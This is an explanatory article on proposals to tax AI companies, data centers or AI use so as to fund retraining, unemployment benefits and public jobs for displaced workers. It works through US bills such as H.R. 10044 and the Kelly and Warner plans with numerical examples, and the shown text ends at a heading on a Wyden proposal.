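# Taxing AI companies to pay for retraining and the transition of workers

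## What would be taxed, who pays now, and what the money is for

An AI tax is a tax on the companies that build or sell artificial intelligence, or on the use of their systems. Many supporters want the revenue to go to people who lose their jobs to the technology. Since 2025, members of the US Congress, state legislators, economists and a few heads of AI companies have proposed very different versions. Some would tax the text a model processes, others the electricity a data center draws, and one bill would require the largest AI companies to hand over half their stock. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), a Vanderbilt University paper, sorts the options by who would pay. Ten fall on data centers, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, and four on employers who automate. The last five are general taxes, such as a value-added tax, that would collect more from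 AI along with everything else.

The idea is older than today's AI systems. In February 2017, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told the news site Quartz that a robot that does the work of a factory worker earning $50,000 a year should be taxed at a similar level, and that the money could pay people to care for the elderly and teach children. The same week, the European Parliament adopted a report on robots by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, but rejected a proposed tax on robot owners to support or retrain workers. That summer, South Korea moved to shrink a tax credit for companies that invest in automation. The press called this the world's first robot tax, although it did not tax robots, and economists have since studied its effect on employment. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces part of the present debate to academic arguments from those years about whether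 tax systems favor machines over workers and how to replace the revenue if payrolls shrink. Skeptics doubted that anyone could define a robot well enough to tax it.

AI is harder to define for tax purposes than a factory robot, which is one machine in one building with one owner. An AI service passes through several companies before it reaches the person whose work it does.

### One AI service and the points where a tax could fall

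When an insurance company buys software to draft its claims letters, the supply chain behind that software starts with a chipmaker such as Nvidia, which sells processors to a data center operator. A tariff or an equipment tax would fall on that sale. The operator runs the processors on electricity and cools them with water. Utilities usually meter both, so a government could charge by the kilowatt-hour or the gallon.

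A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic rents computing time from a data center operator or builds its own data center. It uses the computers to train a model and then to run it for customers, and a sales tax on rented computing time would apply to both stages. Business customers usually pay by the token, the small unit of text or other data that a model reads and writes. Their programs send requests to the model through an API (application programming interface), and the developer counts the tokens in each request and response. A token tax would add a fixed charge per token or a percentage of the price.

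The customer in this case is a software firm, which builds a claims-handling product around the model and sells the insurer a subscription. An AI revenue tax takes a percentage of sales whether or not the seller makes a profit, and it could fall on the developer's sales, the software firm's, or both. If the software firm spends $200,000 on tokens and charges the insurer $500,000, a 5 percent tax on both sales raises $10,000 and then $25,000, so the tokens are taxed twice. To avoid this, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, want token taxes to apply only to final consumers, with sales between businesses exempt. But because the insurer is a business, their rule would exempt its purchase too, even though that purchase replaces a claims clerk.

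Every company in the chain may also have profits, which are already subject to corporate income tax, and shares, which a government could take instead of cash. The insurer is the employer at the end of the chain, so a tax on layoffs or automation would apply to it if it laid off its clerks.

No single point of taxation covers all AI activity. A token tax misses much of the training of new models, as Faivre and Cen point out, and gives companies a reason to bring their AI in-house. An insurer, for instance, could avoid buying tokens by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own hardware. A tax on data center electricity covers both training and use, but it also applies to the servers that stream films and store bank records, unless someone can separate the AI work from the rest.

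### How such taxes work

An excise tax is a tax on one kind of good, service or activity, such as tobacco or gambling. The law can set it as a fixed amount per unit or as a percentage of the price. Suppose a developer sells a trillion tokens at $2 per million, for a total of $2 million. A 5 percent excise raises $100,000, and so does a charge of 10 cents per million tokens. If the price then halves and the volume stays the same, the percentage tax raises $50,000, while the fixed charge still raises $100,000.

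The developer sends in the $100,000, but its customers may bear part of the cost. Economists call the way that cost is finally divided the tax's incidence. The developer might recover $70,000 by raising its prices and accept $30,000 less profit, which means it would bear 30 percent of the tax. The software firms that buy the tokens might pass $50,000 of the increase on to insurers and other clients and absorb the remaining $20,000. The actual split depends on how easily each buyer can switch suppliers or do without.

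A corrective, or Pigouvian, tax charges a firm for a cost it would otherwise leave to others. It is named after Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in 1920. Suppose that for each kilowatt-hour it uses, a data center pays 8 cents and adds another 2 cents to its neighbors' bills. The operator can profit from a computing job worth 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, even though the job's full cost is 10 cents. With a 2-cent tax, the operator drops that job but keeps the ones worth 12 cents.

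The argument for taxing externalities, or uncompensated costs that fall on outsiders, applies less clearly to layoffs than to electricity. Faivre and Cen hold that replacing workers is not in itself an externality, though its wider effects may be. A government loses payroll taxes just as more people need its help. And if AI lowers the value of the same skill across many occupations at once, a displaced clerk cannot simply take that skill to another employer.

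Earmarking reserves a tax's revenue by law for a stated purpose, as the United States does with fuel taxes and its Highway Trust Fund. If an AI levy raised $10 billion and the statute reserved 60 percent for a worker fund, the fund would get $6 billion. Congress could still cut $2 billion from an existing training program in the same year, so total funding for workers would rise by only $4 billion. The fund would also rise and fall with whatever the levy taxed, which might not track the number of people out of work.

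### Three purposes of an AI tax

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to correct harm, to redistribute AI's costs and gains, and to pay for government oversight. The purpose should determine the tax base, which is what the tax is calculated on. A tax meant to correct harm should have a base that is closely tied to the harm and that the payer can reduce, such as electricity use. A tax meant to redistribute should fall where the gains are concentrated, for instance on profits above some threshold, even if those profits aren't tied to any particular harm. Oversight needs much less money. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for the federal center that works on AI standards. A very low tax rate on a large industry would raise many times these amounts.

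Retraining and income support belong mostly under redistribution, which can conflict with a tax's corrective purpose. A corrective tax that works shrinks the activity it targets and therefore its own revenue, while a dependable retraining budget calls for a tax on something companies will not cut back. Many proposals aim to both discourage layoffs and fund help for the people laid off. The more layoffs such a tax prevents, the less money it raises, though fewer people would need help. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that the debate has jumped to the choice of tax before lawmakers have settled what they are trying to do.

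### Why governments worry: most federal revenue comes from work

Apart from harm and fairness, another motive for the tax is government revenue. The US government raised $5.23 trillion in fiscal 2025, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. Just over half came from the personal income tax and 33 percent from payroll taxes, which are charged on wages and pay for Social Security and Medicare.

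How much of that is a tax on work depends on what one counts. The widest measure includes all payroll and individual income taxes. Price and Suresh (2026) put this at 84 percent of 2024 revenue in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a report from the research organization RAND. But people also pay income tax on dividends and business profits, which Korinek and Lockwood exclude. They start with payroll taxes at 36 percent of revenue and individual income taxes at 49 percent, attribute about a fifth of the income tax to business and investment income, and arrive at three-quarters. Ramzanali uses their figure. It includes the tax that retired people pay on their pensions, which AI would not affect in the short run.

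*If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger 2026), a later RAND brief, puts taxes on labor at two-thirds of federal revenue. Using Korinek and Lockwood's shares, that total can include only about three-fifths of income tax revenue, so RAND's count seems to exclude more than business and investment income. The most likely other exclusion is retirement income. All of these counts attribute most federal revenue to taxes on labor.

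An insurance clerk who earns $60,000 a year generates $9,180 in payroll taxes at the rates the Tax Foundation lists, which are 12.4 percent for Social Security and 2.9 percent for Medicare, split equally between employer and employee. The clerk also owes income tax. If the insurer spends the same $60,000 on AI instead, it deducts the cost just as it deducted the wage, but no payroll tax is due. The companies that supply the AI owe corporate income tax only on the part of the $60,000 they keep as profit. If that is $15,000, the federal rate of 21 percent yields $3,150. If they are losing money, it yields nothing. If the AI costs less than the clerk, the saving becomes profit for the insurer, and the Treasury gets at most 21 percent of it.

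The gap widens with pay. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) gives the top federal rates as 37 percent on labor income, 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains, and much capital is held in tax-protected retirement accounts and endowments. Wenger estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, and expects lawyers, analysts, software developers and other well-paid workers to be affected most. Price and Suresh calculate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. Even doubled rates would raise little if competition drove the price of AI down to what it costs to run, because AI companies would then earn little profit.

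All this depends on displaced workers staying displaced, or on income moving permanently from wages to profits. ITIF (2026), a think tank that favors fast adoption of technology, objects that the tax base would erode only if labor's share of national income fell dramatically and for many years. It considers this highly unlikely because it expects most displaced workers to find new occupations. In a Yale team's model, reported by Axios, federal revenue in 2030 changes little if AI boosts growth only slowly. Price and Suresh are less optimistic about the transition, and expect a fiscal shock equivalent to a recession even if workers find jobs at similar pay.

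### What AI companies pay today

The corporate income tax falls on profit, which is revenue minus expenses. Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) have no profits, so they owe no federal corporate income tax. Like any other business, a developer with $20 billion in sales and $25 billion in costs would owe nothing for that year and could deduct its $5 billion loss from part of its profits in later years. A 1 percent tax on AI revenue would collect $200 million from the same company. Supporters of taxing sales like that it raises money from companies without profits, and critics usually object to it for the same reason. Loss-making developers still pay the employer's half of payroll taxes, and their engineers pay income tax on large salaries.

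The big technology companies that sell computing power and distribute AI products are very profitable. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank that campaigns against corporate tax breaks, tracks how much tax they pay. The 2025 figures below come from its *Corporate Tax Avoidance*.

| Company | US profit | Federal income tax as share of profit | Shortfall against the 21% rate | Largest tax break listed |
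|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $144.4 billion | 7.9% | $19.0 billion | Deduction for certain foreign-derived income, $3.9 billion |
| Microsoft | $100.9 billion | 2.4% | $18.7 billion | Depreciation, $12 billion |
| Amazon | $89.0 billion | 1.4% | $17.5 billion | Depreciation, $6.5 billion |
| Meta | $79.4 billion | 3.6% | $13.9 billion | Immediate deduction of research costs, $12.6 billion |

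Nvidia received $6.8 billion in tax breaks, according to ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026), which brings the total for the five companies to about $75 billion. Low tax rates are also common outside technology. The 706 profitable corporations in ITEP's *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts* paid a combined rate of 10.4 percent.

ITEP's "tax avoided" is 21 percent of a company's US profit minus the federal income tax it paid. The figure does not imply that anyone broke the law, and it does not separate AI from search, advertising or retail. Much of it is also tax postponed to later years. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) compare a business that spends $500,000 on a machine with one that pays an employee $500,000 over ten years. The machine's buyer may deduct the whole sum in the first year,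 which saves $105,000 at the 21 percent rate. The employer saves $10,500 a year for ten years. The total is the same, but the machine's buyer gets the money sooner, and a company that builds more data centers every year keeps postponing its tax. A single year's rate therefore exaggerates what the Treasury permanently loses, though not the advantage of buying a machine now over hiring a person.

### What the revenue would buy

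Workers whose occupations disappear would generally struggle to find jobs that match their skills, and some would leave the labor force, according to World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*. Some proposals would fund training for them, including courses and sometimes living costs during the courses. Others would provide income support, which can mean longer or larger unemployment benefits, or wage insurance that covers part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job. For example, a clerk whose pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000 might get half the difference, $7,500 a year, for a limited time. Public employment also has backers in Congress. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, told Thomson Reuters that it would help create jobs for workers left behind by the transition. Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would instead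 pay cash to everyone, about $1,000 per person in the first year, according to estimates that Wamhoff and colleagues cite.

If everyone receives cash, officials don't have to decide who lost a job to AI. They do have to decide that for a program reserved for displaced workers, and it can be hard. Wamhoff and colleagues give the example of a law firm that adopts AI tools and then hires fewer new associates and paralegals. The firm has laid nobody off, and the people it would have hired can't show that they lost a job.

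## The case for a levy on AI sales and use, earmarked for workers

Supporters of a levy on AI sales and use want to tax all AI sales and reserve the revenue by law for workers. When a law firm buys AI and hires fewer paralegals, the sale leaves a record, so the government could tax it without first proving which jobs AI replaced. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, made the case at length in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), an essay for The American Prospect.

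Casar wants AI firms to pay for new jobs because they sell their products on the promise that employers will spend less on labor, and their investors stand to make billions if employers do. The tax would fall on AI providers, at a higher rate for AI that big corporations use than for AI that individuals use. But a provider could pass part of the tax on to customers such as insurers and law firms by raising its prices. This does little to weaken Casar's argument when the customer also profits from layoffs. It is harder to defend when the customer bought AI to help its existing staff and laid nobody off, because that customer would pay the higher price too.

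Supporters also argue that the tax code rewards employers for replacing people. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but nothing comparable on AI, which Casar calls a tax break for automating a job. Bill Gates has made the same complaint. The labor law blog OnLabor calls the price of a token in effect the "wage paid for machine labor," and reports that Gates and executives at the investment firm Bridgewater want a consumption tax on tokens.

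At the rates now under discussion, a levy would offset only part of that tax break. An insurer that lets go a clerk on $60,000 a year saves $4,590, the employer's half of the payroll taxes. If it spends the same $60,000 on AI and the seller passes on all of a 3 percent tax, the insurer pays $1,800 more. But few employers would replace a clerk with software that costs as much. If the AI costs $15,000, the tax adds $450, and the rate would have to be about 31 percent to cancel the payroll tax saving. The levy also shrinks as AI gets cheaper, but the payroll tax saving doesn't, because it depends on the wage. Casar claims only that a tax would start to level the playing field, which is fair. Still, an employer who saves $45,000 by paying for AI instead of the clerk's wage is unlikely to keep the clerk because of a $450 tax.

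Supporters also like the timing of the revenue. If AI use grows quickly and layoffs grow with it, revenue would grow too, and the government wouldn't have to wait for AI companies to turn a profit. The New York Times asked Casar why he didn't raise corporate taxes instead, which many economists consider more efficient than taxing a business input. In the excerpts on TaxProf Blog, he replied that a company's profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas a tax on AI ties the solution to the problem.

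Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued in the press release for Casar's bill, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about replacing millions of workers, and that the country will need the money if it is right. Her argument holds only if AI sales and layoffs rise together. Companies might buy a great deal of AI to make their current employees more productive, and then the levy would raise billions with few displaced workers to spend it on. Or cheap models running on employers' own machines might replace many people and generate hardly any sales.

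*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, proposes token taxes, which are surcharges on the use of models at the point of sale. It compares the economic danger from AI to the four decades of stagnant wages during the first industrial revolution. The paper favors token taxes because they capture value where people use AI, and because governments could enforce them through existing systems for overseeing computing power.

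Casar accepts that a tax may slow the adoption of AI by big companies, but he sees this as partly an advantage, since a delay gives workers time to adapt. He responds to the objection that the tax would help China by saying he doesn't want a race in which workers in both countries lose. This response reflects his priorities but leaves open how much ground American companies would lose.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

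Casar introduced his bill, H.R. 10044, on August 6, 2026, with Representatives Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), lists its referral to the Education and Workforce Committee and to the Ways and Means Committee, which handles tax law.

The bill would create an annual excise tax on companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products run. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill's provisions, describes two calculations, and a company would owe whichever came out larger:

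- **Token calculation:** the fair market value of the tokens the company processes, multiplied by a token percentage.
- **Transaction calculation:** what the company receives for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies, multiplied by a transaction percentage.

The token rate starts at 2 percent and the transaction rate at 3 percent. Both stay there while unemployment is at or below 5 percent and rise by formula above that. Unemployment is measured by U-4, a Bureau of Labor Statistics rate that adds to the headline rate people who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe there is none for them. The tax rates can therefore rise when displaced workers give up looking for work, but not when they take worse jobs.

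Suppose a developer receives $10 billion a year for AI services and has $1 billion in covered transactions with related companies. It processes tokens worth $14 billion at market prices, because it also runs a free chatbot and uses its own model in-house. The last column of the table is based on an illustrative assumption that the formula has doubled both percentages by the time U-4 reaches 8 percent.

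| Calculation | Base | Tax at U-4 of 5% or less | Tax at U-4 of 8%, if rates have doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | $14 billion | $280 million (2%) | $560 million (4%) |
| Transaction | $11 billion | $330 million (3%) | $660 million (6%) |
| Amount owed | | $330 million | $660 million |

The company would owe this even if it lost money that year. The last column also holds sales constant, though they would probably change. If AI caused the unemployment and both of the company's tax bases grew by half, it would owe $990 million. If an ordinary recession caused the unemployment and both bases fell by a fifth, it would owe $528 million, still more than before the recession, and at a bad time. Whether unemployment is a good trigger for a tax on AI depends on how well anyone can tell if AI or an ordinary recession caused it.

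Casar told The New York Times that the tax uses two measures to stop companies from gaming it by changing what counts as a token. In his May essay, he wanted to pair tokens with the computing power used to train and run models. By August, revenue had replaced computing power.

Because the token percentage is lower, the token calculation produces the larger tax only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its taxable transactions, or more than $16.5 billion in the example. A company could reach that level by giving a lot of AI away or by running its model inside a search engine that earns its money from advertising. The token calculation could therefore tax AI use that nobody pays for directly, but only if "processed" tokens include those that aren't sold. The sponsors' summary refers to the tokens that companies sell, which would normally be part of their AI revenue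 already. On that reading, 2 percent of token sales could hardly ever exceed 3 percent of revenue, so the token calculation would almost never increase the tax.

When a company uses an open-weight model, there may be no sale to tax. In that case the bill would tax the company itself if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. An insurer that replaced its claims clerks with a downloaded model would owe the tax even though it bought no tokens. But an insurer that buys AI from OpenAI to help its clerks work faster may pay the tax through higher prices, while a competitor that uses an open-weight model for the same purpose would owe nothing. Companies using open-weight models would therefore have an incentive to say that they are helping their workers rather than replacing them, and tax officials would have to judge whether that was true.

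All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The name echoes the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions during the Great Depression. The new agency would mainly award competitive grants to states, cities, tribes, schools, colleges and nonprofits, which would do the hiring in 17 fields, including child care, housing, health and local news. A person, rather than a machine, would have to perform the main duties of each job. Each job would offer at least 30 hours of work a week, at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, and health coverage comparable to federal employees' coverage.

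Up to 20 percent of the fund each year could go to training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal job training law. PolicyRisk lists no minimum. Of the $330 million in the example, at most $66 million would pay for training. The bill would thus do much more for public employment than for retraining, as Casar intends. He supports retraining, but compares offering only that during mass unemployment to giving swimming lessons on the Titanic. He also rejects a small universal basic income, which he called "dystopic," because he thinks most Americans want to work.

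A displaced insurance clerk would benefit if a local school or clinic won a grant and hired the clerk. The bill sets high standards for those jobs, which makes each one more expensive, so the same revenue will pay for fewer of them. It also gives priority to permanent positions, although the revenue that funds them would rise and fall with AI sales and the unemployment rate. If unemployment dropped back to 5 percent, the tax rates would drop too, and schools and clinics with permanent staff on grant money would need other money to pay them.

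Two large unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, support the bill. Many of their members work in the kinds of services it would fund. Asad Ramzanali, whose paper on 34 ways to tax AI recommends no single approach, also praised the bill in the sponsors' press release.

### Senator Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, first set out his plan in September 2025. His roadmap, introduced in *Kelly Releases AI for America*, estimated that the country could see 12 million job transitions by 2030 and proposed an AI Horizon Fund that leading AI companies would pay for. His reason for the levy differs somewhat from Casar's. He argues that companies driving the technology should help preserve the foundation that made American leadership in AI possible, a reason that would apply even if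 they displaced no workers.

Kelly introduced the bill on September 24, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), it would impose three taxes on the largest technology companies: one on digital advertising revenue, one on AI use (measured by the data the systems generate), and one on the "excess profits" of AI firms.

Revenue from these three taxes would change differently over time. Alphabet and Meta already earn a great deal from digital advertising, so the tax on it could raise revenue at once, but the amount would have little to do with how many people AI had put out of work. The tax on AI use would raise more as AI use grew. An excess profits tax would collect nothing from a developer that is losing money, but it could raise a lot if a few companies ended up with most of the gains. Kelly's mix would probably bring in steadier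 revenue than a tax on AI sales alone, but the link between the tax and the harm would be weaker.

The fund would begin with a $30 billion appropriation, which would let the government help workers before the new taxes had raised much. It would repay the Treasury over time with part of the later tax revenue. Kelly's office did not immediately tell Roll Call how much it expected the taxes to raise each year.

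The bill's clearest promise to workers is a minimum unemployment benefit of 75 percent of previous wages for 26 weeks. For the clerk on $60,000, that is about $865 a week, or $22,500 over the full period. State benefits often replace around half of a worker's wages, up to a cap. If the clerk's state would have paid $15,000, the bill adds $7,500. If it were spent on nothing else, $30 billion would cover that increase for 4 million such workers.

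Other parts of the fund would pay for training, much of it on the job. Grants would create paid routes from service work into careers that depend on "human judgment, trust, physical presence" and personal relationships, on the theory that AI will be slowest to take those over. The fund would also support entrepreneurs and small businesses. A council of AI experts and members from labor, higher education and workforce development would oversee it.

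Casar would offer displaced workers a job, while Kelly would give them more money and time to find one. State unemployment offices can pay higher benefits quickly, whereas the new jobs would require grant applications and hiring first. But 26 weeks of benefits may not be enough for someone whose occupation is disappearing. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported that an October bill from Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, would extend benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps.

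### Proposals from executives and other lawmakers

In 2025, before either bill existed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the federal government take 3 percent of the revenue from model use, to be "redistributed in some way." *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he conceded this was against his own economic interest but called it a "reasonable solution to the problem." People often call this a token tax, but it is a tax on AI revenue. The 3 percent rate matches the starting transaction rate in H.R. 10044. Amodei's remark does not commit Anthropic to the bill, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered Fortune magazine's questions about whether they support the proposed taxes.

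In August 2026, Gates extended the argument he had made about robots in 2017. He called for a tax on both AI tokens and robots because, he said, the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines." He expects many jobs to disappear forever, which would deprive the government of much of the income tax it now collects. His tax would therefore serve both to slow the replacement of workers and to make up for lost revenue, and the revenue would matter more if workers were still replaced quickly.

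Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10 percent surcharge on token charges in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*. The leading AI companies would collect it from their customers, including his own firm. Weinberg chose 10 percent to roughly match what employers pay in payroll taxes, which include 7.65 percent for Social Security and Medicare as well as unemployment insurance taxes.

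Unlike other plans, Weinberg's would leave the spending for later, because nobody yet knows which industries will lose the most jobs, or when. He would put the money in a "lockbox" outside the normal budget, and the law would allow its use only for displaced workers. Even if AI creates as many jobs as it destroys, he argues, the new jobs will often go to different people and arrive at different times. Waiting is a sensible response to the uncertainty, but a later Congress could vote to spend the money on something else, and workers who lose their jobs early would not yet be able to use the money as it accumulated.

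Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had two bills in draft by March 2026. The first would impose what his office called a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue, according to an Axios report cited in *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026). "Progressive" presumably means that companies with more revenue would pay a higher rate. A profitable company that pays $100 million in excise tax can normally deduct it as a business expense and save $21 million in corporate income tax, which leaves the government with $79 million. Because the tax in Schatz's draft is non-deductible, the government would keep the full $100 million.

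Schatz's first bill would also help state and local governments hire people whose jobs had disappeared, much as Casar's would. The second would trigger an automatic federal response if national unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent for two straight quarters. A single bad month would not trigger it, but people could be out of work for half a year before the response began.

Interest in taxing AI extends beyond the United States. Members of Parliament, like American lawmakers and companies, have proposed levies to make up for job losses, but Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026) found the proposals extremely vague and governments struggling to define what they would tax. The closest existing tax in other countries is the digital services tax, a percentage of revenue from certain online businesses. France introduced one at 3 percent in 2019, and Britain introduced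 one at 2 percent in 2020. Neither was meant to help displaced workers, but both tax large technology companies on revenue rather than profit, as an AI revenue tax would.

### What the polls measure

Voters seem to like the general idea. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 survey for Project 270 in which 64 percent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In a June survey for Working Families Power, a progressive group, 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund help for workers.

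Political groups commissioned both polls. The Project 270 figure combines AI companies with big technology companies, which many voters may want to tax for other reasons. The Working Families Power question is about taxing employers that replace workers, while H.R. 10044 would mostly charge the companies that supply the AI, whatever their customers do with it. People who support taxing those employers may not support the bill's tax, particularly if they expect it to raise the price of products they use.

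Retraining is more popular than any of the taxes. The June poll for Working Families Power also found that 85 percent of working-class voters support large-scale retraining and apprenticeship programs for people whose jobs AI changes, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Casar's bill gives training at most a fifth of the money, so its emphasis differs from that of the voters he hopes to win over, though the figure doesn't suggest they would oppose public jobs.

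In the same poll, 73 percent worried about AI causing job losses, and 62 percent feared that it would affect them or people close to them. When Gallup asked a narrower question in August, 27 percent worried that technology could make their own job obsolete in the near future. Many people evidently expect AI to take other people's jobs first, which could weaken support for the levy once opponents raise its cost to consumers.

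### Prospects after the midterms

Neither bill was close to passing before Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections. H.R. 10044 had gained one more cosponsor, Representative Ro Khanna of California, and PolicyRisk lists no roll call votes on it. Kelly's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it. Both will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

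A Democratic majority would not necessarily back either one. Roll Call reported in late September that the party had yet to unite behind one plan for AI's economic effects. Besides Casar's tax on AI sales and Kelly's three taxes, Democrats can choose from levies on data centers and Senator Sanders' plan to take company stock. Republicans have so far been more willing to support bills without a levy. Two Republican senators are among the sponsors of the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would improve tracking of AI-related layoffs and study rapid retraining. A bipartisan House bill would give employers a tax credit for training their workers in AI.

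Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but the budget reconciliation procedure lets certain tax and spending bills pass with a simple majority. Both parties have used it for major legislation. In June, President Trump called for a third reconciliation bill, with $350 billion for defense (EY, 2026).

An AI levy would fit reconciliation fairly well. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, senators can strike provisions from a reconciliation bill if they don't change federal spending or revenue, or if their budget effect is merely incidental to some other purpose. A tax on AI sales raises revenue, and grants from a trust fund are spending. Higher unemployment benefits could also qualify, since Congress used reconciliation in March 2021 to extend a $300 weekly supplement. The detailed job standards in H.R. 10044 would be more vulnerable, because an opponent could argue that the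 rules on hours and leave are labor policy with only an incidental effect on the budget. Casar might have to give up some of those standards to keep the tax and the grants.

Reconciliation avoids the filibuster, but Trump can still veto the bill until his term ends in January 2029, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats could not enact a levy on their own before then unless he supported it or accepted it as part of a larger deal. Casar seems to be planning for that timetable. In an August interview excerpted in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), he predicted that AI would be a big issue in the midterms and a top-level one in the 2028 presidential race.

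## The case for taxing data centers or taking shares in AI companies instead

Some lawmakers want AI companies to pay for displaced workers through something other than a tax on sales or tokens. One group would tax data centers, which are large, hard to hide and usually have metered electricity. Another would take part ownership of the companies instead of taxing them every year. These plans differ from each other as much as they do from Casar's. Senator Mark Warner's bill contains no new tax, while Senator Bernie Sanders' would give the government half the stock of every large AI company.

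### Warner would withdraw a tax break

Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced his plan in the U.S. Senate in July 2026 as the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*. Under its purpose clause, the fund would draw money from AI infrastructure "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly."

The bill would end bonus depreciation, the immediate deduction of equipment costs, for any property used in an AI data center. It sets no tax rate, and owners could still deduct the whole cost over several years. It defines an AI data center as a facility that has at least one graphics processor and is at least 20 percent "used for developing or operating artificial intelligence."

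Suppose a profitable company buys $1 billion of servers. The table compares an immediate deduction with the standard five-year schedule for computers, at the 21 percent corporate tax rate.

| Year | Tax saved with bonus depreciation | Tax saved without it | Change in federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $210 million | $42.0 million | +$168.0 million |
| 2 | 0 | $67.2 million | −$67.2 million |
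| 3 | 0 | $40.3 million | −$40.3 million |
| 4 | 0 | $24.2 million | −$24.2 million |
| 5 | 0 | $24.2 million | −$24.2 million |
| 6 | 0 | $12.1 million | −$12.1 million |

The company pays the same total tax either way. Each year the Treasury would estimate how much extra revenue the change had brought in over the previous 12 months and move that amount into a National Workforce Transition Fund. As long as companies buy more servers every year, the extra tax collected on new purchases exceeds the tax lost on old ones, and the fund grows.

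The transfers and the ban on bonus depreciation end after five years. Companies will still be deducting the cost of their old servers then, and the bill doesn't require the fund to repay the Treasury. So the fund would mostly be spending money that the general budget gives up in the 2030s. This is closer to a loan from future taxpayers than to a contribution from AI companies, which lose only the advantage of paying later. It may still be acceptable for a temporary program, since displaced workers need help when they lose their jobs.

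The Tax Foundation's *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, 2026) estimates the revenue from a similar plan, Warner's other July bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*. That bill would permanently end bonus depreciation for AI data centers, but it exempts buildings with a high environmental rating and creates no worker fund. The central estimate is $29.9 billion over ten years. Nearly all of it arrives in the first five years, and by 2034 the bill reduces yearly revenue. The fund in Warner's worker bill might therefore receive around $6 billion a year at first, perhaps more because that bill has no exemption for green buildings.

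Most of that would come from companies like Microsoft and Amazon, whose largest listed tax break in 2025 was depreciation. A developer with no taxable profit would lose little, because it gets little immediate benefit from bonus depreciation. The 20 percent threshold will also cause problems. Lautz and colleagues point out that Warner doesn't explain how to measure it, and the answer could depend on whether officials count floor space, electricity or computing time. A data center that went from 19 to 20 percent would lose the tax break on everything inside it, including servers that do no AI work.

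### What Warner's fund would buy

Warner's bill is much more specific about training than Casar's H.R. 10044 or Kelly's bill. It would give local workforce agencies money for individual training accounts, which pay approved course providers directly. Providers would have to show how many trainees finish, find work and earn more.

A second program would pay for degrees and credentials in fields where employers are hiring. Students would pay a third of the cost when they enroll and another third if they drop out, so a laid-off insurance clerk taking a $6,000 course would need $2,000 up front and could owe $2,000 more. These charges discourage people from signing up carelessly, but they could also put off someone who has just lost a salary. The fund could also help trainees with housing, child care and transportation.

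Sectoral grants would go to partnerships that train people for a particular industry and include at least three kinds of organization, such as employers, unions and community colleges. Partnerships whose employers promise to interview or hire graduates would get priority.

The employer grants are for companies that expect AI to change their workers' jobs. An insurer could use one to retrain its claims clerks as fraud investigators. It would first sign an agreement with the Labor Department that sets targets for keeping or moving workers and pay standards for those it moves. The government could recover the money if the insurer broke the agreement. Even so, some grants would probably pay employers to keep people they had no plans to lay off.

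The Labor Department would identify priority groups from unemployment claims, wage records and hiring trends, so workers would not have to prove that AI was the main cause of their job loss. These groups include recent graduates and entry-level workers who face falling demand, so someone a law firm would once have hired as a paralegal could qualify. But some of the money will go to people whose troubles have nothing to do with AI.

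### Wyden would tax what data centers earn

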